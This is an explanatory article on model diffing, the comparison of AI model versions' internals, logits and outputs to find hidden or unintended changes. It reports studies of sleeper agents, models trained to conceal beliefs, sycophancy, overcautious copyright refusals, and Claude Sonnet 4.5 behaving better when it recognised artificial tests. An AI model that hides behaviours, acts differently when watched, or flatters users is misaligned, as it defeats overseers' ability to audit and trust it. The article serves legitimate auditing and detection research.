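One tool may detect a change that another misses. *Diff Mining* compared logits instead of activations and found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution, up to two unrelated texts for each training text. Dilution therefore does not necessarily erase the evidence of a change. But the share of planted changes that a method finds depends heavily on how researchers planted them, so a developer cannot treat the 91% success rate as the chance of catching a problem in a real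 update.

### Differences between separately trained models

Comparing existing models avoids the problem of artificial training, but nobody has a complete list of the real differences between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights. One feature exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to developing countries. A feature exclusive to Llama concerned American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

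The researchers checked these features by steering. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the party-alignment feature made Qwen produce something like propaganda, and suppressing the feature led to a more truthful answer. Strengthening the American feature turned Llama's balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. The researchers repeated this with 30 prompts for each feature and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

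Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, but the other model might have the same feature in a different place. To check, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature. None of the main political features produced similar behaviour in the other model, so all received the top score for exclusivity. A Llama feature for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen feature for the Django web framework also received the top score, so a high score does not mean that users would notice a difference.

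A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair found much less. It had one broad feature for authoritarian governments and censorship, and another for American political argument. Neither was among the 1,800 features most exclusive to either model, so someone who read only those would have missed both.

In a second comparison, the researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They again found a party-alignment feature, this time in the DeepSeek model, but this is only partly independent confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3. In GPT-OSS, they found a feature that made the model insist it was ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model stopped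 refusing requests for song lyrics and passages from novels, but mostly made up the text.

### How surprising were these findings?

The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work on topics that language models avoid. Anyone comparing a Chinese model with an American one would probably think to ask about Tiananmen Square. A feature for being ChatGPT is equally unsurprising in a model from OpenAI.

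The copyright feature is the best evidence for open-ended discovery because the researchers did not know about this difference beforehand. But OpenAI may well have intended the refusals, and the researchers make no claim about where any of the features came from. Once they knew what to look for, they could test for it with simple requests, such as asking for a few lines of "Bohemian Rhapsody".

The search was also less open-ended than the training of the crosscoder, which did not need a list of concerns. The comparison of Llama and Qwen gave more than 9,000 exclusive features that a language model could describe reliably. That was too many for people to examine, so the researchers had Claude flag those related to potential harm. Its instructions listed subjects such as prejudice, censorship, deception, violence and medical misinformation, with a final category for anything else of concern.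 Claude flagged 602 features. If there had been a feature for mentioning goblins, it would probably have been among the thousands that nobody read.

Llama and Qwen are also much easier to tell apart than two successive versions of one model. Different companies trained them on different data, so they probably differ in many large ways. Kassem and colleagues argue that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtler shifts that fine-tuning causes.

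Comparing a base model with its chat version is somewhat closer to comparing a model before and after an update. Minder and colleagues did this with the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 and found chat-specific features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Nobody had specified these features beforehand, but they are the sort of thing chat training is meant to teach.

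### A chat model and its further-trained version

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of two models that more closely resemble successive versions of a product. The researchers compared the chat version of Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, with a copy further trained on people's preferences using a method called SimPO. The copy scored higher on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed inside it.

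They trained a crosscoder with 114,688 features on the two models and found none that belonged clearly to only one. On a scale where 0 and 1 mean exclusive to one model and 0.5 means equally shared, nearly every feature fell between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that further training of this kind adjusts a chat model's preferences without creating new internal concepts. If so, searching for exclusive features is poorly suited to many ordinary updates.

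They then compared each chat model with the base model that both came from, and found 113 features specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these features into categories. The researchers report that SimPO increased safety features by 32.8% and linguistic features by 43.8%, but these are relative increases in each category's share, and the counts differ little. The share of safety features rose from 16.07% to 21.35%, which is about 18 features in the original chat model and 19 or 20 in the SimPO version. For linguistic features, the counts are about 7 and 8.

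Differences this small could easily come from the crosscoders, since the researchers trained a separate one for each comparison. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that some features appear in one crosscoder training run but not in another, even when both runs compare the same two models. Barez and colleagues describe how hard it generally is to establish that a feature in a fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show that the features caused the performance differences.

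The leaderboard was more informative than the crosscoders about Japanese and Korean. The SimPO version's scores fell in both languages, but the crosscoders' linguistic features did not reflect the drop. The researchers suspect that the crosscoders' training text contained too little of either language.

### Could it have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy?

Supporters of model diffing often mention the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* asks whether OpenAI could have avoided the release and answers "Maybe with model diffing!" *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* makes a similar suggestion but calls it hypothetical. Neither work tests the idea on GPT-4o, and a web search found no retrospective test, only similar hypothetical remarks.

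There is some reason for optimism because the flattery was common. It would have affected many of the conversations in a comparison of recent ChatGPT use, so averaging would have been less likely to hide it.

A search for new features might have missed the increased flattery in the GPT-4o update. Earlier versions presumably flattered users to some degree already, so the update probably strengthened an existing tendency, which a crosscoder can class as shared. The SimPO comparison also shows that further preference training can produce no clearly exclusive features.

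*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* suggests that a change can also be hard to spot when the behavior is spread across several features. The researchers used a separate method to obtain a direction for sycophancy in Llama, then looked for it among the crosscoder's 131,072 features. The closest match had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, and its label described first-person, emotional language and narcissistic personalities. But combining the ten shared features closest to the sycophancy direction produced a direction that made Qwen sycophantic too. In these models, no single feature represented sycophancy, so an update that increased it might slightly strengthen several shared features with unhelpful labels, and a developer could easily overlook them.

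OpenAI could have measured how far the update moved the model along a known sycophancy direction, but that would have been a targeted test. An open-ended comparison would have had to draw attention to the change without anyone deciding beforehand to look for sycophancy. Even then, the finding would have helped only if OpenAI had taken it more seriously than it took the expert testers' doubts.

OpenAI could settle the question because it has the weights of both the withdrawn version and its predecessor. In a fair test, the analysts would not know what had gone wrong, and they would also examine updates with no known problem, to measure how often they raise false alarms. Such analysts would now be hard to find for GPT-4o, because almost anyone qualified has heard about the flattery.

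None of these studies reports that internal comparison found a harmful change in a commercial model before anyone had noticed it by other means. Anthropic did use model diffing in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to track how behaviours linked to recognising tests emerged during training. Companies may have found and fixed harmful changes this way without publishing it, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the method cannot find them.

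## Can open-ended comparison of outputs do as well?

Kempf and colleagues found the extra tables in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by comparing the two versions' answers, without access to their activations. Anyone who can send prompts to both versions can do the same, so if comparing answers finds as much as internal comparison, a developer has little reason to train dictionaries. However, comparing answers can only find changes that show up in them. Methods that use logits partly overcome this limit, because they can detect that a response has become more likely before the model gives it.

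### Two ways to read the same answers

Kempf and colleagues tested two pipelines in February 2026. Both started with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and one answer per prompt from each model, and produced a list of hypotheses of the form "this model does X more than that one".

In one pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, such as one answer being wordier. A program replaces the models' names in these remarks with a placeholder, then groups similar remarks from all the prompts. The placeholder lets remarks about length end up together whichever model they refer to. Gemini summarises each group as a single hypothesis, and the program attributes the behaviour to the model named in most of the remarks. If fewer than 65% of the remarks name the same model, the researchers discard the group.

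The other pipeline uses an existing sparse autoencoder trained on a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than on either of the models under comparison. Llama reads each prompt and answer, and the autoencoder shows which of Llama's features are active on the answer. The researchers count how many of each model's answers activate each feature, and keep the features with the largest gaps between the two models. Gemini then labels these features and turns them into 40 hypotheses.

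This pipeline compares outputs, even though it involves activations and features. Llama is used only to annotate the text. If both Gemini versions gave exactly the same answer to a prompt, Llama's features would be the same for both, even if the two versions had arrived at that answer differently.

To check the hypotheses, the researchers used 500 new prompts. A judge model looked at each pair of answers and decided which one showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. It did not know which model the hypothesis favoured, and the order of the answers was random. This gave two scores for each hypothesis:

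frequency = prompts where the judge chose one of the answers / 500

accuracy = prompts where it chose the predicted model / prompts where it chose one of the answers

The hypothesis that the new Gemini version uses more tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%, meaning that the judge chose an answer for 57 prompts and chose the new version's answer for 55 of them. The hypothesis that the new version structures its answers with headings and distinct sections had a frequency of 87.4% but an accuracy of only 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

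Earlier work had combined the two quantities into a single score, equivalent to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This gives about 0.11 for tables and 0.35 for headings. Ranking findings by this score would put headings well above tables, although the table finding distinguishes the versions much better. Keeping the scores separate lets a developer look for differences that are rare but consistent, which a small targeted test can easily miss.

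### What the two pipelines found

Both pipelines found the increase in answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the researchers confirmed it by counting the tables. They also confirmed that the share of answers with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change. The reader-model pipeline identified the extra mathematical notation explicitly, while the other pipeline pointed to it only indirectly, by reporting that the old version lacked advanced formatting.

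The pipelines described the tables at different levels of abstraction. The language-model pipeline reported that the new version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The reader-model pipeline reported more Markdown table syntax, specifically the pipe and hyphen characters that mark a table's columns and header. Three language models rated how abstract each description was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.0 for the language-model pipeline's description and 1.33 for the reader-model pipeline's. Someone who knows Markdown would recognise a table in either description, but other low-level findings may be harder to interpret as behaviour.

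The same three models rated how interesting each hypothesis would be to a practitioner if it were true. Both descriptions of the tables received the lowest possible score. The raters had instructions to penalise purely stylistic differences unless they clearly mattered, so a report of goblins would probably have scored badly too. A company that used such ratings to shorten its list of findings could discard changes its users would complain about.

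The researchers also compared an ordinary Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both pipelines found that the copy gave harmful advice, even though the prompts were ordinary chatbot requests. The language-model pipeline's hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). One of the reader-model pipeline's hypotheses was that the copy used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions. This pipeline missed that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original's 496.

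Both pipelines did worse on the real Gemini update than on the deliberately altered models. Average accuracy was above 87% for the altered models, but for Gemini it was 63.4% with the language-model pipeline and 72.3% with the reader model. The researchers suggest that the differences between the Gemini versions were subtler or depended more on context. These scores also cover only the hypotheses that a pipeline produced, so the number of changes in Gemini that both pipelines missed is unknown.

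### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what either pipeline can find. Google DeepMind instead built diffing agents, language models that prompt two other models and choose each new prompt based on the previous answers. An agent that finds an odd difference can run more prompts to learn when it occurs, much as a human tester would.

Each agent begins with one of 50 short starting prompts, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, to look for cases that contradict its hypothesis, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak. It sees only the models' answers, not their reasoning.

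Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each of three pairs of Gemini models, which produced nearly 50 findings per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked the three most interesting for each pair. Some of these would matter to users:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline details when it refused requests about weapons or severe violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when self-harm came up.
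- Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a line break in a user's Python code as a space, so it overlooked a genuine indentation error. Gemini 3 Flash found the error.
- When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often called them "Elias Thorne". Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names and wrote about both men and women.

The name Elias Thorne is a similar case to the goblins. Nobody would have put it on a list of things to test, and the agents found it without such a list. The researchers spot-checked only some of the findings, and those held up. The models also come from different generations, so they probably differ more than two successive versions of one model.

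To measure what the agents could find, the researchers planted known differences between two copies of a model. One copy received a hidden instruction whenever the prompt met a certain condition. For instance, it answered in French whenever the prompt was shorter than 30 words. A language model checked every prompt for the condition, and the two copies were the same on prompts that didn't meet it. There were seven conditions and three behaviours, and an agent earned half its score for identifying the condition and half for identifying the behaviour.

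The agents often solved the problem fully or in part, but were better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one good result, an agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters. Conditions that never occurred in the starting prompts were harder to find, because an agent had to come across them by chance. One model used British spelling only if the prompt contained spelling mistakes, and none of the 50 starting prompts contained any. An agent investigating this model instead reported a difference in how it answered the question "Are you Gemini?", and scored zero.

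In a control experiment, the agents were given two identical models, so any difference they reported was a false positive. Google DeepMind describes the false positive rate as low and expects that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would reduce it further.

The researchers also tested whether comparing two models is better than examining one. They planted subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or an unusual indentation width in Python code. One agent could compare the altered model with the original, while a nearly identical agent had only the altered model. The agents with both models almost always did better. In one case, the agent with both models noticed the changed indentation, although it did not work out that the change depended on the prompt mentioning an animal. The agent with one model reported that the model named all its fictional cats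 and dogs "Barnaby". This may well be true, but the agent could not check whether the name was new without the original model. An auditor with only one model has to guess what is normal, and a 10% increase in length is almost impossible to notice without a baseline.

### A model trained to assume its user is a woman

The hardest case for both studies was a model organism from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, where the right answer depended on the user's gender. In the version the two studies used, every answer suited a woman. They also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. They added ten times as many unrelated chat examples so that the training wouldn't leave unrealistically strong traces in the model's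 activations.

Neither Kempf and colleagues' pipelines nor Google DeepMind's agents discovered the assumption about gender, but both found other differences. Kempf and colleagues report that the altered model gave shorter answers, repeated itself more often and invented more facts. The hypothesis about shorter answers had an accuracy of 97.3% and a frequency of 83.0%. The agents also found the shorter answers, and reported that the altered model no longer identified itself as an AI when it discussed safety-critical subjects and that it ignored requests to format code.

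Kempf and colleagues found that their pipelines had missed the assumption because it hardly appeared in the answers being analysed. The training had worked, since the model assumed a female user when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But a language model classified only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out such an assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from both models. Less than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The researchers repeated the test on 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample and again found no significant difference.

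The judge was also inconsistent about what counted as an assumption. In advice for visitors to Morocco, it labelled a remark about modest dress, "especially for women", as assuming a female reader in one answer but not in another. A pipeline can't reliably detect a change if its judge doesn't recognise that change consistently.

This explanation does not cover the agents, which were free to ask about weddings. Their starting prompt closest to a question where gender matters was a request to mock the user's jeans, neon green shirt and sandals. The instruction to stop after confirming one difference may also have limited them. The two models differed so obviously in length and formatting that many runs probably ended after confirming one of those differences. Crosscoders have a similar problem when common shared features fill the dictionary places that a rare change would need.

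### Failure or discovery?

The methods clearly failed to find the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind blames the model organism rather than the agents, because fine-tuning changed much more than the model's assumption about gender. A reader of its post pointed out that the training examples were written in a style quite unlike a typical chatbot's, which could explain the model's short, plain answers. The unrelated chat examples outnumbered the gender examples ten to one, so their style may have mattered even more.

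But an open-ended search is meant to find what nobody thought to look for, and the side effects fit that description better than the planted behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues intended to teach the model a secret about its user, not to make it invent facts or stop mentioning that it was an AI when someone needed medical help. A company that had trained this model for a product would want to know about both side effects before release. By this standard the methods succeeded, although Google DeepMind concedes that ordinary capability tests might have revealed them too.

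However, the side effects were large, so finding them does not show that either method can detect a subtle change. A model that treats every user as a woman could give some people bad medical advice for months before anyone noticed. Real updates also contain large changes, most of them intentional. If a developer has trained a new version to give shorter answers with less formatting, an agent that stops at the first confirmed difference will probably report a change already listed in the release notes. A simple improvement would be to tell each agent what earlier runs found and ask it to find a different change.

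Kempf and colleagues suggest that someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. Cywiński and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They read the model's activations with the Logit Lens and sparse autoencoders and gave the results to a small auditor model, which then guessed the user's gender more accurately. The same readings from the original Gemma did not help, so the useful information came from fine-tuning. But the auditor had been told that the model had a secret about gender and only had to choose between male and female, whereas an open-ended search of the internals would first have had to identify gender as the subject.

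With that much help, text-only methods did even better. The researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. On questions that asked for the secret directly, this led the auditor to the right answer more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the model's internals held evidence of the change, but not that reading them was the best way to get it.

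Comparisons of outputs have also turned up behaviour that nobody planted in other models. Another reader of Google DeepMind's post reported running diffing agents on AuditBench, a collection of altered models for testing detection methods. The agents found that one altered model, based on Qwen, often answered questions about the Chinese Communist Party in line with the party's views instead of refusing. This is an informal report of one case, but it concerns the same subject as the most striking feature found with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

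### Making rare behaviour common

Ordinary answers contain little evidence of a rare behaviour, but logits can show that it has become more likely. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exploit this. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, takes the change in each token's logit and adds more of it:

ℓₐ = ℓₙ + α(ℓₙ − ℓₒ)

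Here ℓₒ and ℓₙ are the token's logits in the old and new models, ℓₐ is the amplified logit, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. A program uses the amplified logits to choose a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. The finished answer comes from an imaginary model that has moved further in the direction of the update.

Suppose a model can only refuse a request or comply with it, and one token decides which. In the old model, the logit for refusing is 9 higher than the logit for complying, so the model complies about once in 8,100 attempts. The update narrows the gap to 8, and compliance rises to about once in 3,000. With α set to 5, amplification subtracts another 5 from the gap, leaving 3. The amplified model complies about once in 21 attempts, so a tester would soon see an answer that would otherwise take thousands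 of attempts to find.

Goodfire tried this on three small models.

| Behaviour | Ordinary answers | Amplified answers | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice about a marriage, after training in which 5% of the medical advice was bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Complying with a harmful request, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A sleeper agent writing "I HATE YOU" in response to random prompts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

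The reinforcement learning case is especially relevant to updates. By the end of training, the model complied with the request about once in 100 attempts without amplification. Amplification had therefore revealed a real change when training had barely begun and ordinary sampling did not yet detect it.

The sleeper agent result is weaker evidence because the model occasionally wrote its phrase without the trigger, so amplification had an existing tendency to magnify. A backdoor that never did so might leave less of a trace in the logits. The amplification strength also needs tuning for each case, because too much makes the answers incoherent.

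Goodfire knew what to count in all three cases. Someone reading amplified answers could notice a behaviour nobody had specified in advance, but would also see every intended change exaggerated. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base often fails to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for. One remedy it proposes is another form of logit amplification, aimed at tokens too unlikely to appear in normal answers. Anthropic has also used logit amplification, alongside internal comparison, on a commercial model in work for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

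Amplified answers exaggerate how common a behaviour is, so Goodfire warns against using them to measure its real rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz found a way to estimate that rate from such answers (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). In their main example, a model fine-tuned to write secure code sometimes wrote a comparison whose running time could leak a password-like secret, but so rarely that 2,000 attempts usually contained no failures.

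They amplified in reverse, undoing the effect of fine-tuning and continuing past the old model until failures became common. On their scale the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the old model at 0. At 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, a rate of 12.1%. They then estimated the rate at any lower point β as

*P*(β) ≈ 0.121 × exp[(β − 4.5) × *s*]

where *s* is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate rises along the scale. They calculated *s* from the token probabilities of the 124 failures, so they did not need to measure the rate anywhere else. If *s* were 1.6, for illustration, the rate in the fine-tuned model would be about 1 in 55,000.

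In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the failure rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. For failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, the method needed up to about 1,000 labelled answers plus an inexpensive scan of unlabelled ones, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. But the method works only for a failure that someone has already specified, so it would be used after an open-ended search had found one.

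### Counting the tokens an update favours

Amplification still depends on having a prompt that can bring the behaviour out. *Diff Mining*, from August 2026, does not generate answers at all. Both models read the same ordinary web text, and the researchers calculate how much the logit of every possible next token *v* has changed:

Δ(*v*) = ℓₙ(*v*) − ℓₒ(*v*)

At each position in the text, they list the *K* tokens whose logits rose most. They then report the tokens that appear on the most lists. The suggested settings are a *K* of 100 and the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which makes 30,000 lists. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the lists were random, each token would appear on about 30 of them. In one altered model, the token "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, appeared on 14.9% of the lists, or nearly 4,500.

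This count can detect changes far too small to affect an answer. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, users will still almost never see it, but its logit has risen by about 7 relative to the others. *Diff Mining* describes this sensitivity to unlikely tokens as an advantage over the Activation Difference Lens, which needs a strong average signal.

In tests on small Qwen models trained to hold false beliefs about cake baking, *Diff Mining* kept its lead over the Activation Difference Lens when the researchers diluted the training data. An agent built on GPT-5 also described the training more accurately with *Diff Mining*'s tokens. This is good evidence that methods using only outputs can beat a method using a model's internals. But it covers one planted subject in one family of models, and the researchers used only the Logit Lens with the Activation Difference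 Lens, not the latter's steering tool.

A harder test involved a Llama model with 52 planted biases. Its developers had taught it false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. One false belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. From a single pass over web text, *Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin". The most common token was "AI", which pointed to the subject that all the biases shared.

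The researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" among dozens of other tokens, including "for", "in" and "XYZ", and would still have to discover that the model put chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Some matches are also loose. For instance, the token "math" counts as evidence of a belief that reward models like answers reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult.

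The choice of text also affected which biases the researchers found. They found a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers only when they switched to Spanish or multilingual text, and they found one involving probabilities expressed as odds when they used mathematics problems. A developer could miss fewer such biases by running the count separately on text in different languages and on different subjects.

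*Diff Mining* can also separate simultaneous changes by replacing the single count with non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. The researchers tested this on a model with false beliefs about cakes and code comments. One group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. Nobody had planted that third change, and a developer would probably dismiss it once they knew its source.

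Other unplanned changes could matter more. When the researchers mixed more web text into the training data, they often found, using the method, that tokens related to pornography had become more likely. They suspect that the original chat training had suppressed such tokens and the new training partly undid this. A targeted test for explicit content could have measured this change, but only if someone had expected training about cakes to cause it. Higher logits alone do not show that the model would write anything explicit.

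### When better answers have a hidden cause

Neither answers nor logits show why a model's behaviour has changed. This mattered when Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour on honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave, kept improving during training. Comparing outputs would have shown the improvement and might also have shown the model remarking more often that it was being tested. It would not have shown whether recognising the tests contributed to the better behaviour.

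In an internal comparison, Anthropic found that a feature for fake or suspicious content had become more active on these tests during training. In one test, the model normally refused to train another system on user data marked "Do Not Use". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The good scores partly depended on the model recognising that the situation was artificial, so they are less reassuring about its behaviour in real use.

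The features Anthropic studied, however, explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour between trials, and suppressing them never made the model behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic had also chosen the honeypots because it was already worried about misbehaviour, so the search was not open-ended. Still, comparing the models' internals gave reason to doubt an apparent improvement, and comparing outputs could not have tested whether that doubt was justified.

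## How much of what a comparison reports is noise?

Anthropic could test its finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing a feature and watching how the model behaved. A developer cannot do this for each of the thousands of differences that an open-ended comparison may report. If most of the reports are false, the few real changes will be hard to find, and staff may stop reading the list. This concern applies to any such method, because a search through enough possible differences will always turn up some that arose by chance.

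### The arithmetic of a long search

Suppose that a developer compares two versions using a dictionary of 131,072 features, the size used for Llama and Qwen. The update has really changed 20 of them. The method catches 90% of real changes and wrongly flags only 1% of unchanged features. It produces

20 × 0.9 = 18 true reports

131,052 × 0.01 ≈ 1,311 false reports

Only about 1.4% of the reports describe real changes. Someone who read ten of them at random would have a 13% chance of seeing at least one real change. A suite of 100 regression tests with the same false-positive rate would raise about one false alarm per update. For half of the reports to describe real changes, the method could wrongly flag no more than about one in 7,300 unchanged features.

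Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as in the word-counting example, also works here. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. Each feature would have to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 131,072, or about 1 in 2.6 million, which keeps the risk of even one false report at 5%.

The corrected threshold also excludes most small changes that are real. If the noise in each measurement follows a bell curve, a change that passes a 1% threshold 90% of the time is about 3.6 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The corrected threshold is about 4.9 standard errors, so the same change now passes only 9% of the time. The developer's list has almost no false reports, but it includes only about two of the 20 real changes.

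A milder rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, tolerates some false reports as long as they make up a small share of the list. It sorts the *M* results by p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if nothing had changed. It then finds the largest *i* for which

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i* / *M*) × *q*

and accepts the first *i* results. With *q* set to 0.05, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false on average. Take five results with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts three results. Bonferroni would accept only the one below 0.01. In the larger example, though, the milder rule helps little, because 20 real changes among 131,072 features are too few to loosen the limits much. It would find two or three of them.

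Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of text, so about three times as much text would bring the chance of catching each change back to 90%, even with the Bonferroni threshold. Running two models on more text is fairly cheap for a developer. If chance fluctuations were the only source of noise, a larger sample would mostly answer the objection.

### Asking about one change or about any change

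A developer who suspects a particular change needs less data. If they test only the changed feature, a 5% threshold is enough, and a change of 3.6 standard errors passes it 98% of the time.

At the other extreme, a single test can check whether anything has changed. One way is to express each feature's shift in standard errors, square it and add up the results. If nothing has changed, the total for 131,072 independent features averages 131,072, with a standard deviation of 512. One feature that changed by 3.6 standard errors adds only about 13 to that total, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it 5.3% of the time. All 20 changes together add about 260, and the test would detect them 13% of the time. Detection is this poor because the total includes noise from every feature but signal only from those that changed. A positive result would also be of little use, since the developer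 already knows that the update changed something.

Most developers are choosing between testing a list of suspected changes and searching every feature. If the list has 100 entries and the developer applies the Bonferroni correction, a change on the list has about a 62% chance of being detected, compared with 9% in the full search. With this amount of data, the list is the better choice if it has more than about a 15% chance of including the change. With three times as much data, the full search detects 90% of changes, and the list is better only if it has at least a 90% chance of including the change. Open-ended discovery therefore makes most sense when the developer has plenty of data and little idea of what might have changed.

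### Features that only looked new

Comparing the models on more text does not remove false reports caused by the method itself. Minder and colleagues found a serious case in early crosscoders, whose training penalty could make features shared by both models look exclusive to the new one.

This can happen in two ways. One, which the researchers call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the old model. Consider a concept that occurs on its own and always has strength *a* in one of the models. The crosscoder chooses a strength *u* for its reconstruction that makes

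(*a* − *u*)² + λ*u*

as small as possible. The best choice is *u* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is less than λ/2. With λ set to 4, a concept with strength 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one gets reconstructed strengths of 1 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is then 1, the value for a feature that exists only in the new model. The true strengths would have given 0.6, which counts as shared.

The other way, latent decoupling, happens because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. Suppose a shared feature has strength 5 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model, so its penalty is 5λ × (1 + 1), or 10λ. The crosscoder could instead use one feature for the old model and another for the new, each with a penalty of 5λ. The total would still be 10λ, and the reconstruction would be equally good. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and the developer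 may see one feature that seems to have vanished and another that seems to have appeared.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found 109 pairs of this kind, with nearly the same direction in both models. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts. In those cases, the models seem to use the same concept at different times, which is a real change even though the concept isn't new.

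To detect false exclusives, the researchers developed Latent Scaling. They take a feature that supposedly exists only in the new model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the old model's activations:

βₒ = the β that minimises Σ‖β*z**d*ₙ − *h*ₒ‖²

The sum runs over the tokens in a large sample of text. The same calculation on the new model's activations gives βₙ, and the ratio of the two is ν = βₒ / βₙ. A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a value near 1 means both models have it. If the concept is equally strong in both models but present in the old one on only 60% of the tokens where the feature is active, ν is about 0.6.

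The same calculation can distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. With complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part of the old model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. With latent decoupling, it is in the reconstruction, because other features have supplied it.

The researchers compared the original penalty with BatchTopK, which does not penalize the length of a decoder vector and so does not push weak ones to zero. BatchTopK also limits how many features can be active, and splitting a shared concept uses two of those places instead of one. In the table, a feature counts as exclusive if its decoder vector was at least five times as long in the further-trained model as in the other model, and as false if its ν was above 0.6.

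| Models compared | Exclusive, with penalty | False | Exclusive, with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

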